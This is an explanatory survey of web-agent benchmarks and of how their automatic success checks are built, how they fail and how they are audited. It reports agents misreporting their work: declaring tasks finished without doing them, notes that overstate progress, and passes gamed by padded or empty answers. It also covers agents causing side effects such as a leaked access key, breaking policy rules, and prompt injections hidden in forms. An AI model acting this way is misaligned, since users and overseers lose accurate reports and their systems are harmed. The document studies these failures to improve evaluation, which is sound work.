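An agent can do WebArena's tasks from text alone, so Koh and colleagues wrote VisualWebArena to make every task depend on visual information. They kept WebArena's shop and forum and added a classified ads site with 65,955 listings. A quarter of the tasks include a picture in the instruction. In one, the agent sees a photo of a man and has to find something like what he is wearing and add it to the wish list. To check the result, an image model judges whether the item is a polo shirt and whether it is green.

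The writers also labeled each task as easy if a person would need at most three actions, medium for four to nine, and hard for ten or more. A second label rates the visual difficulty, from recognizing a color to reading small print. These labels are useful for testing weak models. Many open models of the time scored close to zero on the medium and hard tasks, so researchers could tell whether a change had helped only from the easy ones.

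Boisvert and colleagues made longer tasks by chaining short ones. To set up a new employee, for example, the agent creates a user account, orders a laptop and assigns the laptop to that user. The benchmark has 341 such workflows, each in two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. In one workflow, the agent removes duplicate expenses. In the explicit version, the instruction is to open the list of expense lines, filter it by a given code, and delete the duplicates so that only one remains. In the other version, the instruction is just "Please complete the following task." The details are in a ticket on the screen, which refers the agent to an article with the company's rules.

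Both versions of a task require the same work, so comparing an agent's results on them shows how much it depends on explicit steps. The comparison revealed little in 2024, because GPT-4o completed 3.0% of the explicit tasks and none of the others. People completed 93.9% of both.

Miyai and colleagues wrote WebChoreArena for stronger agents. Its 532 tasks, made from 117 templates, use WebArena's four main sites and are tedious rather than obscure. An agent may have to collect the review scores from a whole category page, add up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum, or read pricing rules on one page and apply them to an order on another. GPT-4o had reached 42.8% on WebArena but scored at most 6.8% on WebChoreArena, where GPT-5 reached 48.3%.

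People find these tasks hard as well, as a comparison of the human baselines shows.

| Benchmark | Tasks | People tested | Tasks they attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 5 | 170 | 78.2% |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 7 | 230 | 88.7% |
| WorkArena++ | 682 | 15 | 98 | 93.9% |
| WebChoreArena | 532 | 8 | one per template | 50.2% |

The differences seem to reflect patience and preparation as much as ability. Most of the WorkArena++ participants barely knew the software, so they all watched a 15-minute video and explored the platform for another 15 minutes before starting. On VisualWebArena, some people spent five to ten minutes looking for a particular image, then gave up and assumed the task was impossible. On WebChoreArena, some people miscounted or overlooked part of the instruction. Boredom shouldn't affect a program, and GPT-5 already did better than people on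 the store administration tasks (61.4% against 46.7%) and the GitLab tasks (48.8% against 41.4%).

### Testing a task before release

The simplest way to check that an instruction is clear is to have other people look for ways to misread it. For WebChoreArena, three annotators per site presented their tasks to each other and looked for ambiguities and alternative solutions. Many ambiguities still appeared only when an agent attempted the task, so Miyai and colleagues repeatedly ran agents, studied the errors and rewrote the tasks. This took more than 300 hours in total. They also specified the form of the answer in the instruction, for instance by asking for "only the answer without any additional words". Real users seldom do that, but the team preferred reliable grading to natural wording.

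WorkArena++ tests whether each task is solvable by running an automatic script, made by joining the scripts of shorter tasks. If the script runs and the check accepts the result, the task is solvable and the check recognizes at least one correct solution. This doesn't show that the instruction is clear, because the script doesn't use the instruction. The trial with 15 people is better evidence that the instructions are clear.

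WebArena-Pro also filters out tasks that are too easy. An agent attempts each draft, and the developers discard those it solves on the first try. A second annotator then works through the remaining tasks on the running site to confirm that they are feasible, and settles the criteria for success. This check is essential because an agent always fails a broken task, so the filter removes only sound ones. If five of 100 drafts are broken and the agent solves 40 of the others, the share of broken tasks rises from 5% to more than 8%. The tasks that pass the filter aren't necessarily hard for every agent. In the results of November 2026, the best agents complete 62.3% of them.

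A clear, solvable task may still not test what its author intended. WebArena-Pro has 79 tasks that involve audio or video. When its developers gave agents no way to listen or watch, Claude Opus 5.5 still passed 26.6% of them. The developers then picked out 43 tasks whose answers can't be worked out from titles, thumbnails or other page data, and it passed 14.0% of those. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, since a question such as whether a cyclist filmed a video from a first-person point of view has only two possible answers.

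Miyai and colleagues found a similar weakness in WebArena's map tasks. One task is to list all international airports within 30 km of a museum in Pittsburgh. The copied map can't easily search by distance, so agents name the airports from memory and pass the check after hardly using the site. This was one reason WebChoreArena has no map tasks.

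## Checking by program whether a task was done

Even when a task is clear and solvable, its author has to write a program that recognizes the right result. Zhou and colleagues did this for WebArena by comparing answers and by inspecting the sites.

### Comparing answers

WebArena has three functions for comparing answers. The strictest, `exact_match`, gives a score of 1 only if the answer and the reference are identical. In one task, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". An agent that replies "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails. The function suits short answers in a standard form, provided the agent has been told to add nothing else.

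The second function, `must_include`, checks whether a required phrase appears anywhere in the answer. In one task, the agent has to find the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The program looks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", so the agent can phrase the answer in any way. But the function ignores everything else in the answer. An agent that copied out the whole customer list would pass, as would one that named Sean Miller only to rule him out. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns developers about both weaknesses and reports that WebArena accepts answers padded with irrelevant material.

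The third function, `fuzzy_match`, uses GPT-4 to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. One task is to compare the walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh, which are 2h58min and 21min. A phrase search would reject "2 hours 58 minutes" and accept an answer with the two times swapped. GPT-4 can avoid both mistakes. The prompt presents the job as helping a teacher grade a student's answer as correct, incorrect or partially correct, and only "correct" earns a point.

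Zhou and colleagues needed GPT-4 to grade 82 tasks. In 49 of them the answer is a date or a length of time, so the model only has to recognize different formats, and it made no errors on 1,800 generated examples of this kind. The other answers are more varied, and there is less evidence that GPT-4 grades them correctly. It agreed with the human verdict in 39 of 40 gradings checked by hand, but such a small sample can't rule out an error rate of 10%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the grader accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", so an agent that returned nothing could pass unachievable tasks.

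### Inspecting the site

To check an action, the program first runs a locator, a piece of code that fetches the relevant content from the site. A locator can be a database query, a request to the site's API, or a line of JavaScript that selects one element of a page. The program then applies `exact_match` or `must_include` to the result.

For the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", the locator returns the address of the agent's final page. This must be identical to the GitLab address that lists the merge requests assigned to the user. An agent that ended on the same list with a different sort order in the address would fail.

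The task of asking on the forum whether a visitor needs a car in New York City has a longer check, with four lines:

1. `url = locate_latest_post_url(s)`. Here s stands for the states recorded during the run. The locator uses the last one to find the address of the latest post.
2. `body = locate_latest_post_body(s)`. The program opens that address and uses JavaScript to read the text of the page element that contains the post.
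3. `must_include(url, "/f/nyc")`. A post's address includes the name of its forum, so this line tests whether the agent chose the New York one.
4. `must_include(body, "a car in NYC")`. This line tests whether the post contains the expected words.

Suppose an agent is supposed to ask a question but instead posts "I'm selling a car in NYC, $4,000 or best offer" in the New York forum. The run still passes because the page's address and the post's text both contain the required strings.

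Suppose an agent posts "Do I need a car in New York City?" in the same forum. This is what the user wanted to know, but the run fails because the post doesn't contain "NYC". The instruction doesn't name a forum either, so a question with the required wording would still fail on the third line if the agent posted it in a travel forum.

An agent that is trying to do the task is unlikely to advertise a car by accident. It is much more likely to spell out "NYC", although the instruction contains the words "a car in NYC" and many agents will copy them. For this task, false negatives therefore seem a more realistic danger than false positives.

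The locator also relies on the element's internal name, `submission__inner`, to find the post, so it stops working if someone renames the element. On a self-hosted copy, that can happen only if the testers update the forum software.

### What different kinds of evidence miss

Answers, addresses and page text are the easiest evidence to collect, but a check can also use other evidence. The table applies seven kinds of evidence to one invented task, buying a bottle of shampoo, and gives a failure that a check using each kind could miss.

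| Evidence | What the program tests | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent reports that it placed the order | There is no order |
| Address | The browser is on the confirmation page | The order is for the wrong product |
| Page content | The confirmation page names the shampoo | The page leaves out the delivery address, which is wrong |
| Stored record | The database has an order with the right product and address | The agent also changed the user's password |
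| Difference between starting and final state | The order is among the changes | The agent posted the user's phone number publicly and then deleted the post |
| Checkpoints | The agent earns points for the product, the address and the payment | The agent gets most of the points but never pays |
| Events | The site logged a payment for the shampoo | The agent canceled the order afterward |

A careful author can prevent some of these failures by adding conditions. But each condition takes work to write and may reject a correct run.

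**Stored records.** WorkArena++ checks tasks against the final records in ServiceNow's backend. These are usually better evidence than a page, which shows only some of the fields and may format them differently. The program can test individual fields, such as the model and quantity in a laptop order, but it doesn't check any field or record that its author left out.

**Differences in state.** *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) compares the state before the run with the state after it. Its replicas of commercial sites keep all changes in the browser's local storage, where a website can save data on the visitor's computer. When the agent has finished, it opens the address /submit. A program then works out what has changed and checks the changes against a list of expected values, all of which must match exactly.

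One example task is to book, for December 12 to 14, the place where the user last stayed in London, and to send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay. Exact matching works well for checking the property and dates but badly for the message, because there are many good ways to write it.

Garg and colleagues use a language model with a written list of criteria to grade tasks that ask for information. Tasks that combine a question with an action must pass both this check and the storage check. *WAREX* used REAL's model grader instead of its storage check because its team considered the grader more accurate. A deterministic check can be wrong even though it always gives the same verdict on the same data.

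*TheAgentCompany* gives partial credit for intermediate checkpoints. For example, an agent told to ask a colleague for a figure and enter it in a spreadsheet could earn a point for asking. *OSWORLD 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task on average. It tests them all on the final state and in no fixed order, so agents can take different routes. Language models decide 11.5% of the total score, for instance by judging whether an email is appropriate, and programs decide the rest.

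Giving partial credit raises agents' scores considerably and can change their ranking. The best agent in OSWorld 2.0, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. When both could take several actions per turn, Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 (18.2% against 13.0%) but had a slightly lower partial score (48.9% against 49.5%).

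For someone choosing an agent, full completion is usually the better measure, since a half-completed expense claim doesn't get anyone reimbursed. Partial scores are more useful to developers, who need to see progress on tasks their agent can't yet finish. But the checkpoints must test what the task requires. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the program checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route.

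### Events recorded by the page

A site's final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) therefore built six sites that record each meaningful step as it happens. The sites, all in Russian, are a marketplace, a bookshop, a grocery service, a rail ticket office, a hotel search and a document store. They are based on well-known services, but the developers removed the brand names and used neutral addresses so that a model couldn't rely on memorized details of the originals. Each run has its own address, site state and event log.

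Each event has a name and parameters. For example, when an agent puts something in the basket, the page logs a `basket_add` event with the item and the quantity. The log also contains clicks and keystrokes, but the checks use only 19 types of meaningful event. The 152 tasks have 521 conditions in total, an average of 3.4 each. A task counts as done only if the log satisfies all its conditions, and no language model is involved in checking this.

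One task is to buy an economy-class train ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg. Its seven conditions cover the departure city, the destination, the date, the train, the fare type, the basket and a successful payment. An agent that picks the wrong fare satisfies six of them but scores 0.

The order of the events doesn't matter, and one matching event anywhere in the log is normally enough to meet a condition. For quantities, however, the program uses the last event. If an agent adds two units to the basket and then a third, it fails a condition that requires two.

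These rules can miss some mistakes. An agent could choose the right date, change it to a wrong one and still satisfy the condition on the date, unless a later event reveals the change. It could also buy an extra product that the task didn't request without violating any of the listed conditions. The conditions also can't require one step to come before another. Emelyanov and colleagues think an agent is unlikely to produce the right events without doing the task, because many conditions require specific items and dates. They haven't yet tested this by trying to fool the checks.

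#### Changing one control at a time

An agent that fails to book a train may have misunderstood the task or been unable to operate the calendar. WebPageBench can help distinguish these causes. It has several versions of controls such as the date picker, and every version produces the same event, so its developers can replace one control without changing the instruction or the success conditions.

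On the rail site, for example, the standard version shows a calendar, and the agent clicks on the day. Another version has a plain date field, where the agent must convert "4 October 2026" into the numeric format the field expects. The rail and hotel sites have six versions of the date control between them. Other controls that vary include the city selector, the search box and the guest counter.

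The developers wrote 65 tasks by hand and made 87 variants from 25 of them. Of these variants, 70 change a single control, 12 only switch the page to dark colors, and five change three controls that share a screen. For an agent setup h and a control w, the measure of sensitivity is

Δ(h, w) = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants

The calculation uses only originals that have a variant for that control. If an agent completes eight of ten bookings with the calendar and five of ten with the plain field, Δ is 0.3.

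Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published any values of Δ, because their leaderboard results don't separate originals from variants. The design is good, but it has not yet produced evidence of how much the form of a control matters. Even a large Δ would need interpretation, since a new control also changes the page's code, the positions on the screen and the number of actions required. Each agent setup also ran only once, so some of any difference could be due to chance.

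The variants affect the overall scores. The hotel site has eight of the 65 original tasks but 45 of the full 152, so an agent that can't do the tasks on that site loses almost 30% of the points, mostly on variants of the same few tasks.

#### Declared and confirmed success

WebPageBench also records whether each agent signaled that it had finished. Across the leaderboard's 24 combinations of a model and an agent setup, agents declared a task finished without confirmation from the log in an average of about 15% of tasks, with a range from under 1% to 41%. The table converts some of the published rates into numbers of tasks. OpenManus and OpenHands are agent setups that work with different models, while Fara and OpenCUA are models that work from screenshots.

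| Agent | Declared finished (of 152) | Confirmed by the log | Declared but not confirmed | Confirmed but not declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 152 | 90 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 97 | 95 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 152 | 125 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 70 | 87 | 1 | 18 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 110 | 64 | 46 | 0 |
| Fara-1.5-9B | 87 | 97 | 12 | 22 |

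The results depend heavily on the agent setup. With OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna signaled that every task was finished, including 62 with no confirmation in the log. With OpenHands, the same model had only five such cases. With OpenManus, Gemini 3.8 Flash also signaled that every task was finished, but with OpenHands it completed 18 tasks without signaling that it was done.

OpenManus seems to produce the "finished" signal at the end of nearly every run, whatever happened in it, so the 152 signals don't show that GPT-5.6 Luna judged each of those runs a success. Either way, "finished" from such an agent gives a user almost no information. Some of the 62 cases could also be due to faults in the conditions rather than in the agent's work.

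Agents on other benchmarks make the same kind of mistake. Garg and colleagues observed that agents often rely on their own account of what they did instead of checking the current page. One agent had to put two products in the basket but failed to add the second. A program that accepted the agent's own report would miss such errors.

### Side effects and rules

Most checks test whether the expected change took place. If an agent is told to delete one scammer's reviews and deletes every review in the shop, a program that looks only for the scammer's reviews will find none, and the run will pass.

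Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend also checking that things that ought to stay the same haven't changed. Comparing the starting and final states suits this well because it lists every change in the stored data. The program could then reject any run with an unexpected change. REAL's scoring rule requires all the expected values to be present, but it doesn't penalize an extra change unless one of the conditions covers it.

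A strict rule against unexpected changes is hard to apply to large programs such as Magento. They change data on their own during a run, for instance when they record a login or update the stock. Whoever writes the check would need to list the changes to ignore, and if the list were too short, the check would fail runs in which the task was done correctly.

Testing that nothing else changed isn't enough either. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them if it leaves the data unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, and that this was enough to beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

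Authors can only test for harm they have thought of. OSWorld 2.0 has separate side-effect checks for some of its tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab as instructed, but included a file with a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and still downloaded 372 MB of audio files, which filled the disk. A check on the uploaded project or the finished audio wouldn't necessarily reveal either problem.

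#### Checking rules as well as results

Some actions, such as opening a confidential report, are wrong even if they cause no unwanted change. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents follow explicit rules while they work. Its 375 tasks run on WebArena's GitLab and store administration sites and on SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relations. The tasks have 3,057 rules, about eight each.

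The rules cover six areas. An agent may have to ask before it deletes a customer record, stay out of financial reports, or leave a field empty rather than invent a bank account number. It should ignore malicious instructions hidden in a form, and if it sees a maintenance message, it should stop and report it. If rules conflict, the organization's come before the user's. For example, the agent must keep a new code repository private even if the user asks for a public one.

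The program needs a record of the whole run to check these rules. It can check the visited addresses against a list of forbidden ones, count certain actions, or compare everything the agent typed with the correct data. For a rule about consent, it looks for a message to the user and measures how similar the text is to a template. This method could easily reject a polite request in unusual words. A simulated user always approves the request so the run can continue.

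Levy and colleagues call their main score Completion under Policy. For a set of T tasks, it is

CuP = (1/T) × Σ C(t) × N(t)

where C(t) is 1 if the agent completed task t, and N(t) is 1 if it broke no rule during that task. Both are 0 otherwise. An agent that completes a task but breaks one of its eight rules gets nothing for it.

On average, three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but about 38% of those completions involved at least one rule violation, leaving only 15.0% of tasks completed without one. The agents received the rules with every page, so they weren't simply uninformed. The rate of completion without violations fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on those with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed.

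All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so these rates don't describe current agents, but they show that a plain success rate can hide many violations. A low number of violations can also be misleading. The weakest agent, WebVoyager, had the smallest gap between the two scores (12.8% and 10.3%) because it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply.

### Grading the outcome or the process

The case for grading only the outcome is good. People use agents to get things done, and usually don't care which menu the agent opened. With an outcome check, unlike with action matching, an agent doesn't lose marks for taking another good route. The same check also works for agents that operate in very different ways, such as clicking on screenshots or reading the page's code.

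The main argument for grading the process is that a score of 0 or 1 gives so little information. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to find a message from a colleague and react to it with a fire emoji. One agent never found the message, and another found it but chose the wrong emoji. Both scored 0, although their developers would need to fix different problems.

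Chung and colleagues built WebStep, a benchmark with 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted sites, to study such differences. Each site runs on a formal model of its states and the transitions between them. The agent clicks and types as usual, and the software translates these actions into larger steps, such as searching, filtering, opening an item or taking the final action. Many tasks include decoys that look the same as the correct item in a list and differ only on their own pages, so the agent has to open and compare several items.

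Chung and colleagues then split success into exploration and execution. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its first final action was the right one. Execution is the success rate among the runs where exploration succeeded.

| Agent | Overall success | Exploration | Execution | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
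| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 |

The three small agents had similar success rates, but UI-TARS was better at finding the right item and GUI-Owl was better at finishing the task afterward. Fara took about half as many actions as UI-TARS and saw less of the relevant information than any other agent. Its developers might therefore train it to look at more items before it decides.

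This kind of analysis requires sites built for the purpose, so researchers can't simply apply it to Magento or GitLab. Some of its measures also bring back a mild form of action matching. To find an agent's weak skills, Chung and colleagues take a shortest solution and check whether the agent used each type of step in it. An agent that finds an item by browsing when the reference solution uses the search box will seem to lack a skill that it didn't need.

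For most tasks, the outcome should decide the score, and records of the process should help developers understand the result. A step should count toward the score only if the user would object to the agent skipping it, such as asking permission before deleting a customer record. By this standard, some of WebPageBench's conditions are too strict. Its hotel tasks require events for choosing the city, the dates and the number of guests. If the site allowed an agent to enter all of these in the URL, the agent could bring up the right list of hotels and still fail.

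## How often the checks are wrong, and how they have been repaired

In 2025 and 2026, four groups of researchers published audits that compared the verdicts of success checks with what agents had done. One group found that WebArena's scores are too high. The other three mostly found completed tasks that the checks had marked as failed, which makes scores too low. These findings are compatible, because one check can make both kinds of error and the groups looked for different ones.

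### How the errors combine in a score

A recorded score depends on three quantities. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of completed tasks that pass the check, and f the share of uncompleted tasks that pass it. Then

recorded score = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The first term counts the deserved passes and the second counts the false positives. For a perfect check, s is 1 and f is 0, so the recorded score equals p.

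Suppose a check passes 80% of completed tasks and 4% of uncompleted ones. The table shows the scores of three invented agents.

| True success rate | Deserved passes | False positives | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 32.0% | 2.4% | 34.4% |
| 80% | 64.0% | 0.8% | 64.8% |

The same check overrates the weakest agent and underrates the other two, because a weaker agent produces more failures that the check can wrongly pass and fewer successes that it can wrongly reject. The two errors cancel out when p = f / (f + 1 − s), which is about 17% here. False positives were therefore a more serious problem in 2023, when the best agent on WebArena scored 14%, than they are for today's much stronger agents.

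Errors also make agents look more alike. If s and f are the same for two agents, the recorded gap between them is the true gap multiplied by s − f. The true gap between the second and third agents in the table is 40 points, but the recorded gap is only 30.4.

### Programs and model judges compared with experts

To estimate both s and f, researchers have to review passes as well as failures. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) did this for *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 recorded runs by agents built on four language models, drawn from five benchmarks including WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena. For each run, an expert answered questions such as whether the agent had succeeded and whether it had caused side effects. Annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, so some apparent errors in the checks are matters of opinion.

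The comparison measures precision, the share of passed runs that the experts also considered successful, and recall, the share of successful runs that passed, which is the same as s. The benchmarks' own programs had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of only 55.9%.

By these figures, if the experts counted 300 successes, the programs would pass about 168 of them, plus 32 runs that the experts considered failures. The recorded total would then be 200, or two-thirds of the experts' count. The programs' scores also ranked an agent built on a Qwen model and one built on GPT-4o in the opposite order from the experts.

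Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges on the same runs. A model judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. The judges recognized more of the successes than the programs did, but at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures, compared with about 16% for the programs. The judges often made this error because they took the agent's own account of what it had done as true. They also missed details of the instruction.

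Which method is better depends on the purpose. A judge that misses few successes can help testers find runs that a program wrongly rejected, as long as a person confirms them. Using the same judge to select training examples is riskier, since nearly a third of the selected runs would be failures.

The judges in this comparison are now old, and stronger models probably do better. In a later audit, described below, two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labeled recorded failures. They agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts, but that doesn't show that either model is right.

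### Passes that the agent didn't earn

Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass a benchmark without doing its tasks. They estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. Two of the causes are the padded answers and empty replies described earlier.

For an agent that does nothing, p is 0, so its entire score of 4.4% consists of false positives. An agent that attempts the tasks would gain less from this fault because it would rarely return an empty answer.

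The model grader also accepted a clearly wrong answer. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the agent reported 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhou and colleagues tested the grader on dates and lengths of time, but not on answers where it has to add two numbers before comparing the total with the reference.

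These weaknesses matter more when developers use the check to train an agent. An agent rewarded for every pass could learn to list everything on a page, because the check does not penalize extra items and the list sometimes includes the right answer. Ordinary agents are not trained to do this, so the range of 1.4 to 5.2% may not apply to agents trained with the check.

### Failures that the agent didn't deserve

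Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They took 93 runs from AgentRewardBench and 57 from published tests on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark that preceded OSWorld 2.0. They sorted each run into one of four groups:

- **Genuine failure.** The agent didn't do the task.
- **False negative.** The agent did the task, but the check rejected the result.
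- **Broken task.** The task was impossible, the reference answer was out of date, or the environment prevented the agent from finishing.
- **Unclear.** The record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labeled all 150 runs. For each run they labeled a genuine failure, they also gave a cause, such as a bad plan or a misplaced click. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 runs on which the models' verdicts or causes differed, and a sample of 30 on which they matched. For the other 46 runs, the models' shared label was final.

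| Benchmark | Recorded failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. Sixteen were false negatives (10.7% of the 150) and seven were broken tasks (4.7%). The broken tasks were mostly in AssistantBench, where agents answer questions using live websites.

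All five errors on WebArena came from comparing answers. One task was about the top ten posts in a books forum. The agent correctly listed the five that recommended a single book, but the check marked the run as failed.

WorkArena, which checks records and fields in ServiceNow's database, had no wrong verdicts in the sample. In one run that it correctly marked as a failure, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". A program can compare a database field more reliably than a sentence because the field has a fixed form. But the samples are small. With the method Dong and colleagues use for their overall figures, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42% for WebArena and 0% to 14% for WorkArena, so the true rates could be much closer together than the observed 21.7% and zero.

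The reviewers disagreed with one another quite often. On the 104 runs that everyone labeled, Claude Sonnet considered 7.7% of the recorded verdicts wrong and GPT-5.5 considered 13.5% wrong, while the two groups of people considered 13.5% and 20.2% wrong. The two groups agreed with each other on 85.6% of these runs, but each of the newer models agreed with each group on only 76.0 to 81.7%. This set is harder than average because it contains every run on which the models disagreed.

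Screenshots helped the models find false negatives. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the records, one model found 8 instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10. A judge given only text may not be able to tell that the page shows a completed task, and will tend to accept the recorded failure.

### A review of every failed run

Gan and colleagues reviewed every recorded failure of GPT 5.5 on one benchmark, WebArena-Lite, in four settings. All four used the added analysis and memory prompts described earlier. Two also gave the agent a written guide to the task, which included useful pages and fields but not the answer. The agent had 15 or 25 steps and tried each of the 165 tasks once per setting.

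Reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They looked first at the state of the site, then at screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. The agent's own notes came last and could never outweigh what the site showed. Reviewers accepted correct answers in another format, harmless extra words, any order if the task didn't specify one, and changes to the site that the check had missed. They didn't accept half-completed forms or answers that no page supported.

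One task was to create a sales report for February. The agent entered the dates but never ran the report, so the task still counted as a failure, although the agent had recorded substantial progress in its notes. The notes often overstated progress. In the setting with the most successes, seven of the 102 genuine failures were recorded in the notes as 100% complete.

| Written guide | Step budget | Recorded successes (of 165) | After review | s, if there were no false positives |
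|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 15 | 49 | 58 | 0.84 |
| yes | 15 | 49 | 61 | 0.80 |
| no | 25 | 43 | 57 | 0.75 |
| yes | 25 | 51 | 63 | 0.81 |

The review added between 9 and 14 successes per setting, or 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The last column comes from the formula. In the bottom row, the recorded score is 51/165 and p is 63/165. If f is zero, s is 51/63, or about 0.81, so the check rejected almost one in five completed tasks.

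Some of these corrections depend on what counts as completing a task. In one run, GPT 5.5 had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by the fourth step. It then wrote its closing action in an invalid format, and the software recorded an error even though the agent later ended the run correctly. The invalid format would matter far more to a company that feeds the agent's output into another program than to a person waiting for the answer.

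Zhu and colleagues take the stricter view that breaking a stated format rule is a real failure. This seems right when the instruction states the rule clearly and the rule has a purpose outside the benchmark. A tester who takes this view would recover fewer than 12 runs in the bottom row, so p would be lower and s higher. Auditors should therefore publish their correction rules along with their totals, as Gan and colleagues did.

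### Why the audits don't contradict each other

Gan and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, as did Dong and colleagues. This kind of review can change some failures to successes but misses undeserved passes, so the corrected score can only stay the same or rise. Zhu and colleagues looked for undeserved passes on WebArena, which could only lower its scores.

If the precision from AgentRewardBench applied to the 51 recorded successes in the bottom row, about 16% of them, or eight runs, would be false positives. The agent would then have completed 43 of the tasks recorded as successes and 12 of those recorded as failures, for a total of 55 instead of 63. The recorded score would be only four tasks too low. With these figures, s is 43/55, or 0.78, and f is 8/110, or 0.07.

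The precision on these runs may well be higher than 84%, because WebArena-Lite includes repaired tasks and the AgentRewardBench figure covers five benchmarks and older agents. But the example shows that 63 is an upper estimate. Someone would have to review the 51 passes to find the true number.

The audits also express errors as shares of different totals. The 12 recovered runs in the bottom row are 7.3% of all tasks, 10.5% of recorded failures and 19% of completed tasks. The 15.3% from Dong and colleagues is a share of recorded failures, while the recall of 55.9% from Lù and colleagues means the programs rejected 44.1% of completed tasks. Much of the difference between 15.3% and 44.1% comes from the choice of total.

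The results for WebArena differ even when both are measured as a share of recorded failures. Gan and colleagues found that 47 of 468 recorded failures (10%) were wrong across the four settings, compared with five of 23 (22%) for Dong and colleagues. The second sample is small enough that its true rate could be close to 10%. Fewer errors would also be expected on WebArena-Lite, because its developers had already repaired some wrong reference answers. GPT 5.5 may also be better than the earlier agents at giving answers in the form the check requires.

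### Errors that change a comparison

If the check had the same error rate for every agent, the ranking would still be right. The values of s in the table above range from 0.75 to 0.84, although the model and the tasks were the same.

Without the guide, raising the step limit from 15 to 25 made almost no difference to the agent's successes, which numbered 58 and 57 after review. The recorded number fell from 49 to 43, mostly because the check rejected nine completed tasks at the lower limit and 14 at the higher one. A developer who trusted the recorded scores might have concluded that extra steps do harm and set a lower limit.

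Review also changed the measured effect of the written guide. With 15 steps, the check recorded the same score with and without the guide, but review found three more successes with the guide than without it. With 25 steps, the check recorded a gain of eight tasks, which review corrected to six.

Correcting the verdicts doesn't settle whether the guide helps. With 25 steps, the agent completed 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it. If the guide had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 39% of the time (exact test, p = 0.392). Gan and colleagues also warn against comparing the two step budgets directly. Comparing the recorded and corrected numbers still provides good evidence about the check, because both describe the same runs.

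The value of s can also change as developers get to know a benchmark. If s were 0.81 for every agent and f were zero, no agent could score more than 81%, and the top WebArena leaderboard score of 74.3% would mean a true success rate of about 92%. That seems too high, given that students reached 78%. The developers of the leading agents have more likely studied rejected answers and adapted their prompts to the forms the checks accept. Part of the progress in recorded scores may therefore come from better formatting, which matters when comparing a carefully tuned agent with a new one.

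### WebArena Verified

Human review corrects the scores of one set of runs but leaves the faulty checks in place for the next agent. ServiceNow researchers therefore repaired the benchmark by auditing all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and correcting checks that didn't match their task's instruction. They published the result in 2025 as WebArena Verified, which keeps WebArena's sites but replaces the way an agent reports its result and the way a program checks it.

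#### A structured answer

In the original benchmark, an agent ends a run with free text, but the new version requires an answer in JSON with four fields: the type of operation (retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page), the status, the retrieved data and any error details. The status is either success or one of the error codes that replaced "N/A".

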